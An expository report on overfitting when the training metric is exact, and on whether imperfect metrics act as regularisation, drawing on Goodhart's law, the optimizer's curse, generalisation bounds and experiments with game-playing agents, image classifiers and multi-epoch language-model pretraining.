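# Overfitting with a perfect training metric, and imperfect metrics as regularisation

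## The two claims and the terms they depend on

Overfitting occurs when a machine learning system fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. A separate problem occurs when the training score is only a stand-in for what the makers wanted, and the system becomes good at the stand-in instead. People often blame overfitting on this second problem, but either can occur without the other.

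Suppose an email provider wants a spam filter that misclassifies as few messages as possible. It labels 1,000 messages as spam or legitimate and trains the filter to lower its error rate on them. Error rate is exactly what the provider cares about. After a short period of training, the filter misclassifies 20 of the 1,000 messages and 3% of next month's mail. After longer training, it misclassifies only 2 of the 1,000 but 5% of next month's mail. The spammers have not changed their habits in the meantime. The filter has come to rely on coincidences in the 1,000 messages. For example, the word "Thursday" might have appeared in four spam messages and no legitimate ones.

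The first claim is that an exact metric does not prevent overfitting. A training metric is the rule that scores the system's output on each training case, and it is exact if its scores match the goal on every case. The second claim is that an imperfect metric, which scores at least some cases differently from the goal, can reduce overfitting. For instance, the provider might penalise the filter slightly for extreme confidence even when its verdict is correct. Error rate does not depend on confidence, so this metric scores many messages wrongly. It could still lead to fewer mistakes next month if the filter had been reaching extreme confidence by memorising oddities.

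Both ideas came up in 2017 in the comments under *Tests make creating AI hard*, a forum post about how to set goals for AI researchers. The post recommended working from an explicit model of the goal. One commenter asked what would happen if that model were perfectly accurate, and expected the same problems to return. The commenter added that an inaccurate model might help by reducing overfitting "in some sense", but would also increase underfitting, the failure to pick up real patterns. It would probably help in some cases and hurt in others, and it would be difficult to guess which beforehand.

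### Training risk and true risk

Making the claims precise takes a few definitions. The workload is the full distribution of cases that the system will meet in use, and the sample is the finite set of cases available for training. A loss is a score for which lower is better. For error rate, the loss on a message is 1 if the filter gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The training risk of a model f on a sample of n cases is its average loss there:

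R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ loss(f, case i)

The true risk is the expected loss on the workload, that is, the average over all the cases the model could meet, with each weighted by how often it occurs:

R(f) = E[loss(f, case)]

True risk always uses the exact metric, whatever metric the makers train on. The generalisation gap is R(f) − R̂(f). For the longer-trained filter, R̂(f) is 0.002 and R(f) is about 0.05, so the gap is about 0.048.

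The word "about" is needed because next month's mail is only another sample. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) warns against treating error on a test set as the true risk, since that can hide noise in the test set, repeated use of the same test data, and differences between the test data and the real workload. If the filter's true error rate is 5% and the provider checks it on 1,000 fresh messages, noise alone will typically move the measured rate by 0.7 of a percentage point in either direction.

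In this report, a new case is a new message. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, points out that statisticians historically often studied prediction for the same inputs with newly drawn outcomes, as if the provider asked other people to relabel the same 1,000 messages. Machine learning almost always deals with new inputs, and Curth shows that textbook intuitions from the older setting can fail for them.

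### Two senses of overfitting

Some writers use "overfitting" for the gap between training and held-out performance. *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) subtracts the training loss from the held-out loss and says that people generally diagnose overfitting when the result is well above zero. There is no agreed threshold, although research papers tend to present overfitting as something a model either has or lacks.

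Other writers say a model overfits when it is worse than it could have been. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) describes a model that fits its sample so closely that its true risk exceeds that of another model with a higher training error. The two versions of the spam filter are an example. This is harmful overfitting, meaning further fitting to the sample that raises the true risk.

A wide gap often does no harm. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the best predictive models in deep learning often do far better on training data than on held-out data, and that the gap matters only where it prevents lower error on new cases. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) describes a taxonomy of overfitting for models that fit noisy training data perfectly. Overfitting is benign if the model still predicts well, tempered if its error on new cases is above the ideal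 but under control, and catastrophic if that error is not under control. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) remarks that people call the benign and tempered kinds overfitting only because the gap is positive.

Ranade and Sahai also constructed a case in which a good model does terribly on its own training data. A learner has to predict a number from d + 1 measurements. One direction among them carries the signal, with strength γ, and the other d directions are noise, but the learner does not know which is which. It gets a single training example, and can build its predictor only by scaling that example up or down. The metric is squared error in training and in testing, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. With γ = 100 and d = 1,000, their formulas give these results:

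| How the learner scales its predictor | Training error | Error on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the training example exactly | 0 | 0.83 |
| To do as well as possible on new cases | 81 | 0.09 |

The example consists mostly of noise, so a predictor that fits it exactly gives the signal only about a tenth of the weight it should have. Giving the signal nearly its full weight also scales up the noise, so the prediction on the training example is 10 when the right answer is 1. This training example is stylised, not drawn at random from the test distribution, but Ranade and Sahai report that the effect persists when training and test data come from the same distribution.

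The claim about exact metrics is nearly trivial if overfitting means the gap, because choosing a model for its low loss on a sample favours models that happen to suit that sample. The claim is more substantial if overfitting means a rise in true risk, and whether that happens varies from one system to another. The claim about imperfect metrics depends on this second meaning, because a useless model can also have a small gap. For example, a filter that lets every message through has about the same error rate on the sample as on the workload. An imperfect metric helps only if it leads to a model with a lower R(f).

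Statisticians split the expected error of a learning method into bias, which is systematic error, variance, which changes from one sample to another, and noise that no method can remove. As Bandeira and colleagues explain, accepting some bias can reduce variance enough to lower the total error. Regularisation means changing training so that the result depends less on the particular sample, which usually adds bias. Their main example is ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients, rather than the squared error alone. An imperfect metric may have a similar effect, depending on how it is wrong.

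### What a perfect metric would be

Whether a perfect metric rules out overfitting depends on which part of the metric has to be perfect. It could be the rule for scoring a single case. The spam filter's metric was perfect in this sense, because the provider agreed with the score it gave for every message, but the filter still overfitted.

It could also be the whole quantity R(f). Overfitting is then impossible by definition, because the metric and the true risk are the same number, so one can't improve while the other worsens. But nobody with finite data can compute this metric. A provider would in effect need all its future mail, correctly labelled. Bandeira and colleagues describe the true risk as something we want to minimise "but cannot calculate in practice", since the distribution of cases is almost always unknown.

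Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, describes the nearest thing to an exception. Suppose that training goes through the data once and never returns to a case. Each batch of cases is then fresh, in the sense that the model's current weights w do not depend on it. The average loss on the batch is therefore an unbiased estimate of the true risk at those weights:

E[batch loss | w] = R(w)

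On the first pass, sufficiently small steps that lower the loss on each batch will, on average, lower the true risk too. This no longer holds on a second pass, because the weights already depend on the cases. Aitchison uses this argument to explain why large language models show little overfitting in their initial training, when they often see each piece of text only once. The argument doesn't provide the value of R(w), and a single pass over 1,000 messages may well end before the filter is any good. But it does show that, with an exact metric, the harm comes from going back over a finite sample.

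### The metric gap and the sampling gap

In a 2022 essay, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein described ordinary training as using "a proxy objective on a proxy dataset". In his example, he wants an image classifier to label a standard set of test images accurately. Training on the test images would be cheating, so he trains on other images. He also cannot easily train on accuracy, because it changes in jumps and gives the usual gradient-based methods no slope to follow. The usual replacement is cross-entropy, a smooth loss that is high when the model gives the right label a low probability. Such a replacement is called a surrogate loss.

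Sohl-Dickstein writes that the proxy and the goal improve together at first. Later the proxy keeps improving while the goal stalls. He calls this both overfitting and an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If optimisation continues, the goal often gets worse, which he calls the strong version of the law. In a footnote, he reserves "overfitting" for the proxy becoming better than the goal, not for the goal getting worse in absolute terms.

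The two substitutions usually occur together, as in his example, but either can occur alone. A researcher could train on accuracy itself, using slower methods that need no gradient, and still have only a limited set of images. Another could train on cross-entropy with an endless supply of fresh images. The essay's toy experiment involves only a shortage of data, since its measure of fit was fine. Sohl-Dickstein fitted models with 4, 10 and 10,000 parameters to the same ten points. The 4-parameter model passed smoothly near the points, and the 10,000-parameter model went through all of them and stayed smooth in between. The 10-parameter model also went through them all, but only by behaving wildly everywhere else.

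A little algebra separates the two effects. Write M(f) for a model's average score under the training metric over the whole workload, and M̂(f) for its average score on the sample. If the training metric and the goal share a scale, then

R(f) − M̂(f) = [R(f) − M(f)] + [M(f) − M̂(f)]

The bracket R(f) − M(f) is the metric gap, which is zero when the metric is exact. The bracket M(f) − M̂(f) is the sampling gap, which is zero when the data are complete. That gives four situations:

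| | Complete data | Sampled data |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact metric** | Neither gap. The training score is the true risk, and overfitting is impossible. | Sampling gap only. The system can overfit although every single score is right. |
| **Imperfect metric** | Metric gap only. The system gets better at something other than the goal, and more data will not help. | Both gaps. They may add up, or the wrong metric may make the system less sensitive to the sample. |

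Almost all real training belongs in the bottom right cell, the only one where an imperfect metric could reduce overfitting. With complete data, an imperfect metric has no benefit, except perhaps making optimisation easier. The table assumes that the sample comes from the same distribution as the workload. If training cases differ systematically from those in use (distribution shift), collecting more of them will not make the data complete.

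### Is overfitting a case of Goodhart's law?

Several authors besides Sohl-Dickstein have answered yes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) says that overfitting can be thought of as a special case of the law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) formalises this: the goal is to minimise the expected loss over an unknown distribution, and the measure is the same loss averaged over a training set. This is the top right cell of the table. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes two forms of the law that resemble the two senses of overfitting: a weak form, where the goal stalls short of its best value, and a strong form, where optimisation drives it down.

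Gao and colleagues studied a setting with more than one proxy. Developers train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then use its predictions to train a language model. In a forum discussion of the paper, one reader counted two levels of proxy, the reward model's departure from real preferences and the usual difference between training and deployment. This reader suggested that regularisation might be the general remedy for Goodhart's law. Another participant counted three levels: the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar answers, it does not capture the ratings perfectly even where it has data, and the ratings do not always reflect what people wanted. This participant expected regularisation to help a lot, but not where the data are faulty or the simplest rule that fits them is a bad one.

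In the table's terms, ratings that don't reflect what people want create a metric gap, and collecting more such ratings would reproduce the mistake. The reward model's errors are harder to classify. They are a metric gap for the language model that trains on its scores, but some of them exist only because the reward model was trained on a finite sample of ratings.

Commenters on *Tests make creating AI hard* argued over the same question in 2017. One wrote that overfitting is "the same thing as goodhart's law". The commenter who had raised the subject of inaccurate models replied that this was more or less the point already made. Another disagreed, arguing that the law is broader because its standard examples include adversaries who set out to break the proxy, which does not happen in overfitting. *The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse*, a post from the same period, makes this case in more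 detail. Some failures are statistical, as when the highest-scoring option owes its score partly to luck, or when a correlation that holds for ordinary options fails for extreme ones. Others involve an agent with its own aims, and the post considers these closest to the original law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also doubts that the original law was meant to cover selection for lucky scores.

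The objection looks right. Overfitting fits the usual wording of the law well enough, but the law also covers plenty of cases that are not overfitting. In the 2017 post's example, a company rewards programmers for the number of lines they write, and an employee responds with a script that generates useless code. The company would still be rewarding useless code even if it counted every line the employee ever produced, with no sampling.

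## Why an exact metric overfits a finite sample

An exact metric leaves only the sampling gap. If a learner picks a model for its low loss on a sample, that model will on average do worse on new cases than on the sample.

Suppose the email provider picks the filter f̂ from a set of candidates because it has the lowest error rate on the provider's 1,000 labelled messages. The messages are a random sample of the workload, and error rate is exactly what the provider cares about. Let g be the candidate with the lowest true risk. The provider cannot identify g.

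1. On every sample R̂(f̂) ≤ R̂(g), because f̂ has the lowest training risk of all the candidates. Averaging over samples gives E[R̂(f̂)] ≤ E[R̂(g)] = R(g).
2. No candidate has a lower true risk than g, so R(g) ≤ E[R(f̂)].

Since R(g) is the lowest true risk available, the two lines combine into

E[R̂(f̂)] ≤ min R(f) ≤ E[R(f̂)]

Line 1 relies on the fact that the expected minimum of several random numbers never exceeds the smallest of their expected values. A single die averages 3.5, but the lower of two dice averages about 2.5. *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization* (Kleywegt and Shapiro) gives the same argument for planners who choose a decision by its average cost in a set of simulations. *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs via Sampling* (Bayraksan and Morton, 2009) explains this in terms of "inside information". The planner ought to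 prepare for everything that could happen but prepares only for the cases in the sample, so the result looks too good.

The step E[R̂(g)] = R(g) is valid for g but not for f̂. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, explains the difference by imagining a swap between a training message and a future one. If the provider fixed the filter in advance, the swap makes no difference on average, so the filter's score on the sample is an unbiased estimate of its true risk. If the provider used the sample to choose the filter, the swap could have changed which filter was chosen, so the training messages are no longer representative of future messages for that filter.

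StatLect's *Overfitting* writes the training risk as R̂(f) = R(f) + [R̂(f) − R(f)], where R(f) is the true risk. A learner that minimises the training risk favours models with low true risk, which is the aim, but it also favours models whose training risk happens to be lower than their true risk. The training risk alone doesn't show how much each term contributes.

The proof also splits the expected gap into two parts. The first, min R(f) − E[R̂(f̂)], is score inflation, the amount by which the selected model's expected training risk falls below the lowest true risk of any candidate. The second, E[R(f̂)] − min R(f), is excess risk, the expected increase in true risk from selecting f̂ instead of g. Score inflation is zero only if g has the lowest training risk, alone or in a tie, on every possible sample. Excess risk is zero only if the learner always selects a model as good as g. Both conditions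 hold if there is just one candidate, or if one candidate beats the others on every case. Otherwise, there is usually some chance that random variation in the sample will put another candidate ahead.

These are statements about averages. An unusually hard sample can still make a model look worse than it is.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

Selection alone can produce a large gap, without any training in the usual sense. Take 1,000 classifiers that all guess, so that each is right on half of the workload, and score them on the same 100 cases. Each score has an average of 50% and a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. If the guesses are independent, the highest of 1,000 such scores lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the average:

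0.5 + 3.24 × 0.05 ≈ 0.66

The winner scores 66% on the sample but will be right on 50% of new cases, like every other candidate, even though all 100,000 marks were correct. In the terms of the proof, this 16-point gap is entirely score inflation. The excess risk is zero because no candidate was better than the winner.

A standard bound limits how misleading such scores can be. Consider one model h that the learner fixed in advance, with a loss between 0 and 1. A result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that its training risk understates its true risk by more than ε at no more than exp(−2nε²). With |H| candidates, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most |H| times as large. Setting that product equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the bound in Seldin's textbook. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

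R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The bound covers all the candidates at once, so it also covers the one with the best score. For 1,000 candidates, 100 cases and δ = 0.05, the extra term is √((6.91 + 3.00) / 200), or about 0.22. A winner with a 34% error rate on the sample could therefore have a true error rate as high as 56%, which is consistent with the actual rate of 50%. For a single candidate, the term would be 0.12.

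The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Getting the extra term down to 0.05 takes about 2,000 cases for 1,000 candidates and about 3,400 for a million. The bound assumes that nobody designed the candidates by looking at the sample. Counting candidates can also exaggerate the problem, because near-identical candidates tend to get lucky scores on the same samples. Seldin notes that the problem depends on how varied the candidates are, and for models with continuously adjustable parameters he counts the different ways they can label the sample.

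Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is the chooser's average disappointment. With 30 such options, it would be about 2.

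The curse weakens when one option is clearly better than the rest, but much more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects a simulation error in their original results. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published, and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the chooser finds the best option 98% of the time.

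*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) equates the bias in the two-line proof with the optimizer's curse and relates it to overfitting in machine learning. *Selection Is Not Learning* (2026) proves that the winner's score is on average no lower than its true value even when the candidates' errors are correlated, as they usually are when all candidates are scored on the same cases.

The same effect complicates work on language models. Some tools repeatedly rewrite a model's instructions and keep the version that scores best on a fixed set of problems. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimates how much improvement such a search would appear to find if no version were really better than the original. For one tool, with 20 evaluations on 50 mathematics problems, a rule of thumb gave about 8 percentage points. An empirical reference distribution for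 the best of 20 had a median of 6.2 points and a 95th percentile of 9.8, so an observed gain of 6 points would be weak evidence of progress. The rule of thumb is rough, partly because successive versions resemble each other, so 20 evaluations give fewer than 20 independent chances of a lucky score.

### Fitting noisy labels

Most training adjusts a model's parameters instead of picking from a list. For squared error, the statistician Bradley Efron gave an exact formula for the resulting gap, which he called optimism. The DATASCI 415 course notes *Degrees of freedom in (statistical) learning* derive it in a few lines.

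Keep the inputs of the n training cases fixed, and imagine drawing a second set of labels for them. Each label is a true value plus random noise with mean zero. Write yᵢ for the training label of case i, yᵢ′ for its fresh label and ŷᵢ for the model's prediction. When the squares are expanded, the terms in yᵢ² and yᵢ′² have equal expectations and cancel, as do the terms in ŷᵢ². The difference between the two expected errors is then

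(2/n) Σ E[(yᵢ − yᵢ′) ŷᵢ]

The fresh label has the same mean as the training label but is independent of the prediction. What remains is a covariance:

expected error on fresh labels − expected training error = (2/n) Σ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

The formula holds for any prediction rule. Its covariance term measures how closely the prediction for a case follows that case's training label. A model that ignores the labels has no optimism. A model that repeats each training label has a covariance equal to the noise variance σ² on every case. Its training error is zero, and its error on fresh labels is 2σ², half from the noise it memorised and half from the noise in the new labels.

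In linear regression, a model predicts a number by multiplying each of d features by a coefficient and adding up the results. Least squares chooses the coefficients with the lowest squared error on the sample, and for this method the covariances add up to σ²d. The optimism is therefore 2σ²d/n. If the true relationship has the form that the model assumes, the two errors lie at equal distances from the noise variance:

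- expected training error = σ²(1 − d/n)
- expected error on fresh labels = σ²(1 + d/n)

With 100 cases, 50 coefficients and a noise variance of 1, the expected training error is 0.5 and the expected error on fresh labels is 1.5. Even a model with the correct coefficients would have an expected error of 1, because the noise is unpredictable. The gap between the two expected errors is therefore half score inflation and half excess risk. *An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias* (2026) derives the same shrinking factor for the training error, one minus the ratio of parameters to cases, as an approximation for models fitted by maximum likelihood.

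The formula applies to new labels for the same inputs. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) also points out that the classical theory makes this assumption, and Curth warned about this older statistical setting. A spam filter has to classify new messages, and new inputs make the result worse. If the 50 features are independent and normally distributed, the expected error on entirely new cases is 1 + 50/49, or about 2.02. The error is higher because the sample will by chance contain little variation in some combinations of features. Least squares estimates the effect of those combinations badly, and a new case may depend heavily on them.

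### From a wider gap to a worse model

None of this yet shows that the learner should have stopped earlier. In the example of the guessing classifiers, the winner's score was misleading, but choosing it did no harm. Extra fitting is harmful only if it raises the true risk.

Linear regression gives an exact condition in a simple case. Suppose the features are orthogonal, meaning uncorrelated in the sample, and scaled so that each has an average square of 1 in both the sample and the workload. The learner can then decide about each coefficient separately. Let θ be the true value of one coefficient.

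If the learner leaves the feature out, it is in effect using a coefficient of zero, which adds θ² to the true risk. If it fits the feature, it gets an estimate that is right on average but varies from sample to sample with variance σ²/n, and this adds σ²/n to the true risk. So fitting the coefficient lowers the true risk only if

θ² > σ²/n

The training error falls either way, by θ² + σ²/n on average. With 100 cases and a noise variance of 1, σ²/n is 0.01, and the break-even point is a coefficient of 0.1:

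| True coefficient θ | Expected change in training error | Expected change in true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0100 | +0.0100 |
| 0.05 | −0.0125 | +0.0075 |
| 0.1 | −0.0200 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.0500 | −0.0300 |

A coefficient of 0.05 reflects a real pattern, but one so weak that, with 100 cases, the learner would do better to ignore it or shrink its estimate towards zero. However, the learner has only the estimate, not the true coefficient. The estimate for a useless feature has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it will be further than 0.1 from zero about a third of the time.

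Fitting 50 useless features by least squares adds 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 to the true risk. A model that always predicts zero has a true risk of 1, and least squares raises it to 1.5 while lowering the training error from 1 to 0.5, which is harmful overfitting with an exact metric. If each of the 50 coefficients were really 0.2, the model that always predicts zero would have a true risk of 3, and least squares would halve it to 1.5. The training error would again end at 0.5. The gap between training error and true risk after fitting is 1 in both cases, so the learner cannot tell from its size whether fitting was a mistake.

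The condition applies to coefficients that the learner can estimate separately. It does not directly extend to models with far more parameters than cases, and some of these models can fit noise with little harm.

Selection can do the same kind of damage. Suppose the 1,000 classifiers that guess are joined by one that is right 60% of the time. On 100 cases, the good classifier will usually score between 55% and 65%, while the luckiest guesser scores about 66%. The good classifier gets the highest score only about one time in eight. A provider who picks the highest scorer of the 1,001 therefore gets about 51% accuracy on new cases, on average, instead of the 60% it would have had by testing the good classifier alone.

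A rule that accepts only measured improvements does not solve this. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems in which a language model proposes changes to itself or its tools and keeps those that raise its score. Suppose a change would lower accuracy by 2 points, and the measurement is unbiased with a standard deviation of 2 points. The measurement will still show an improvement about 16% of the time. By the paper's formula, such changes, when accepted, are overrated by about 3 points on average, so they look like an average gain of about 1 point. If most proposals are harmful, a system that tests enough of them can accumulate changes that make it worse.

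### Overfitting without label noise

The regression example depends on noise in the labels, but a model can also overfit when every label is correct, because a correct label on one case may carry no information about another.

In Seldin's example, a learner must predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or odd day of the month. Suppose there are 2,000 students, and the learner sees the IDs and birthdays from 1,000 random draws, possibly with repeats. It can use any rule that assigns "even" or "odd" to each ID. Birthdays are fixed, so there is no noise, and the metric scores every answer accurately. The learner can avoid all errors on the sample by memorising it. But it has no basis for predicting the other students' birthdays, so about half of its answers for them will be wrong.

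Seldin uses this to show that the true error rate is at least 25% on average. With repeats, the learner will see only about 790 different students, so about 1,210 are unseen and the error rate is about 30%. The finite-class bound is too loose to be useful here because, with 2 to the power 2,000 possible rules, it allows a true error rate of more than 80%.

The whole 30% gap is excess risk, unlike the gap for the guessing classifiers. There is no score inflation, because the best possible rule, which gets every birthday right, also makes no errors on the sample. Memorising did no harm, though. Guessing for every student would have given an error rate of 50%, and the learner does better because some of the later students were already in the sample. This benefit mostly disappears where cases rarely recur, as with email.

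Overfitting can also do harm when the labels are clean. In the example with one good classifier, the labels could all be correct and completely predictable, and the guessers could be fixed rules that each happen to be right on half of the workload. Some of them would still be right on more than 60% of a small sample, and one of these would usually beat the better classifier on that sample. Similarly, the spam filter could learn from 1,000 correctly labelled messages that "Thursday" indicates spam.

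### What removes the effect

More data helps because chance effects average out in a larger sample. With 1,000 cases instead of 100, the luckiest of the 1,000 guessers would score about 55%, and the classifier with 60% accuracy would almost always score higher. In the regression example, 1,000 cases would bring the expected training error to 0.95 and the expected error on fresh labels to 1.05.

How quickly this optimistic bias shrinks with more data depends on the problem. In regression it is proportional to 1/n, so ten times as much data makes it ten times smaller. When many candidates are about equally good, it can shrink only in proportion to 1/√n. Bayraksan and Morton illustrate this with a planner who chooses a number x between −1 and 1 and pays x times a random amount that averages zero. Every choice has an expected cost of zero, but in any sample the average amount is a little above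 or below zero, and the planner picks whichever extreme would have made money. The apparent profit is about 0.8/√n, which is 0.08 with 100 observations and 0.008 with 10,000. In the numerical experiments of *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021), the bias often fell slowly and could still be significant in large samples.

Considering fewer candidates also reduces the effect, since there are fewer chances for a bad one to be lucky, but the set may no longer contain a good one. Seldin compares the problem to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. A larger group is more likely to include an excellent archer, but also more likely to include a poor one who hits the centre by luck. This is again the trade-off between bias and variance, and using an exact metric doesn't resolve it.

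Scoring a model on cases that played no part in choosing it removes the sampling bias. If the provider scores the winner of the 1,000 guessing classifiers on another 100 cases, its expected score is 50%. A test set works this way, as long as the provider does not then choose among many models by their test scores.

Aitchison's argument about a single pass through the data applies the same principle at every step of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks. This method adjusts the model's weights a little after each case or small batch to lower the loss on it. Because each case is new, the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) can turn a standard proof that the method converges into a guarantee about new cases. The learner finds a model with low true risk without computing its training risk. The two-line proof still applies to any model that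 minimises training risk, but this learner doesn't try to minimise it.

The guarantee no longer holds on a second pass, because the model has already trained on the cases. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, studied this effect for convex losses, which have no separate valleys where training could get stuck. After one pass over n cases with a suitable step size, the excess risk is of order 1/√n, the best that any method can guarantee. After a second pass with the same step size, it can be as large as a constant that does not shrink as n grows.

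They proved this by constructing a problem with many more parameters than cases and a loss whose sharp corners steer the second pass towards a model that fits the sample but fails on new cases. They also proved that a single pass can leave a model with a high training risk even though its true risk is close to the best possible. A small gap between training risk and true risk therefore cannot explain why the first pass succeeds.

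A second pass over the same data is not always harmful. For convex losses, *Train faster, generalize better* (2015) obtained guarantees for several passes comparable to those for a single pass. It balanced how far training lowers the loss on the sample against how much the result depends on any one case. Vansover-Hager and colleagues find a sharp difference between losses with corners and smooth losses, where overfitting develops more slowly.

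## What experiments show when the training metric equals the goal

In theory, the harm from reusing a finite sample can range from none to severe. Researchers have measured this harm by keeping the metric fixed and varying only how much data a system trains on or how often it reuses that data.

### Game levels and endless images

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that learn a video game, CoinRun, by trial and error. A program generates the game's levels from random seeds. The agent starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right, a regularity that matters only if later levels put the coin elsewhere. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt. Reaching the coin is the only source of reward and also defines success. The training metric therefore matched the goal very nearly exactly, differing only in a slight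 discount on later rewards and a small bonus for varied actions.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and others on an unlimited supply. Every agent practised for 256 million time steps, so the agents differed only in how often they met the same levels. The new levels in the test came from the same generator. These are average success rates over five repetitions, for a small neural network and a deeper one:

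| Training levels | Small network, seen levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, seen levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 93% | 76% | 98% | 91% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 100 levels, the small network solved nearly all of them but failed on a third of new ones. With the same amount of training on fresh levels, it succeeded 90% of the time, so being limited to 100 levels lowered its success rate by 23 percentage points. The deeper network needed far fewer levels to do well on new ones, although people often expect larger models to overfit more.

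The table doesn't show whether the agents fitted their levels too closely or simply had too little to learn from. But Cobbe and colleagues also tried several kinds of regularisation when training on 500 levels. Penalising large weights helped on new levels, and replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones helped more. The original agent therefore did worse on new levels than it could have after training on the same 500.

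Other games needed even more data. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 training mazes. In a harder platform game with many coins, training on more levels eventually raised the score on the training levels too, from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mix of easy and hard levels, which works as a kind of curriculum.

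Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, made a similar comparison for image classifiers and found that reusing data did much less harm. In their "Real World", a network trains on 50,000 images for up to 100 passes. In their "Ideal World", an identical network trains for the same number of steps but never on the same image twice, which requires up to 5 million images. No suitable dataset was that large, so they generated 6 million images resembling CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories, and labelled them with an existing classifier.

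Nakkiran and colleagues stopped training both networks when the Real World network's training error reached 1%, or when it reached its limit of passes through the training data, if that came first. They then compared the networks' soft errors on new images. A network's soft error is one minus the probability it gives to the correct label, and the difference between the two networks' soft errors is called the bootstrap error. Across 500 randomly chosen network designs, the two soft errors were often within 3% of each other, even though one network had seen up to 100 times as many different images.

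The Real World networks often had a wide generalisation gap, but a network that never reused an image did only slightly better on new images. Reuse had therefore done little harm, and most of the gap came from the low training error.

Nakkiran and colleagues list several exceptions. The bootstrap error was larger with small samples and without data augmentation (random crops and flips that make an image look slightly different each time). It can also be large in linear regression, or when the test error goes up and down during training. CoinRun with 100 levels looks like another case of a small sample. Performance there is 23 points worse with reused data than with fresh data, but only about 2.5 points worse with 16,000 levels.

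The results also depend on which score is used for evaluation. Nakkiran and colleagues trained the networks on cross-entropy, and when they measured it on new images, the Real World network did drastically worse than the Ideal World one. As the Real World network trained to convergence, its weights kept growing, so it gave nearly all the probability to one label, whether or not that label was correct. This hardly affects the error rate, but cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes severely. Reusing the images would therefore have done serious harm for a researcher who wanted accurate probabilities, for whom cross-entropy was an exact metric, but very little for one who wanted only correct labels, for whom it was an imperfect metric.

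### Language models that reread their training text

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the cross-entropy of those predictions. If the goal is to predict new text from the same source, the training metric and the goal are identical, and the loss on held-out text estimates the true risk.

Developers used to have enough text to train models without repeating much of it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the computing power used for pretraining quadruples. It therefore studies how to train the best model from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power.

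The experiments used 200 million tokens of web text. With a model of 300 million parameters and standard settings, the held-out loss fell over the first several epochs, or passes through the text, but rose again after too many. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Both results show harmful overfitting with an exact metric. An earlier formula for repeated data predicted that extra epochs would always lower the loss, but its creators acknowledged that they had left out most of the runs that overfitted.

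Much stronger weight decay prevented most of the damage. Weight decay shrinks a model's weights slightly towards zero at each training step, and developers commonly set its strength to 0.1. Kim and colleagues searched for the best combination of weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs at each size:

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
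| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, every increase in size lowered the held-out loss. For a model with N billion parameters, the loss was close to 3.43 + 0.05/N, which extrapolates to 3.43 for an infinitely large model. The best models were trained on the text for 8 or 16 passes. Vansover-Hager and colleagues proved that a second pass can be ruinous in the worst case, but ordinary language modelling is evidently far from that case.

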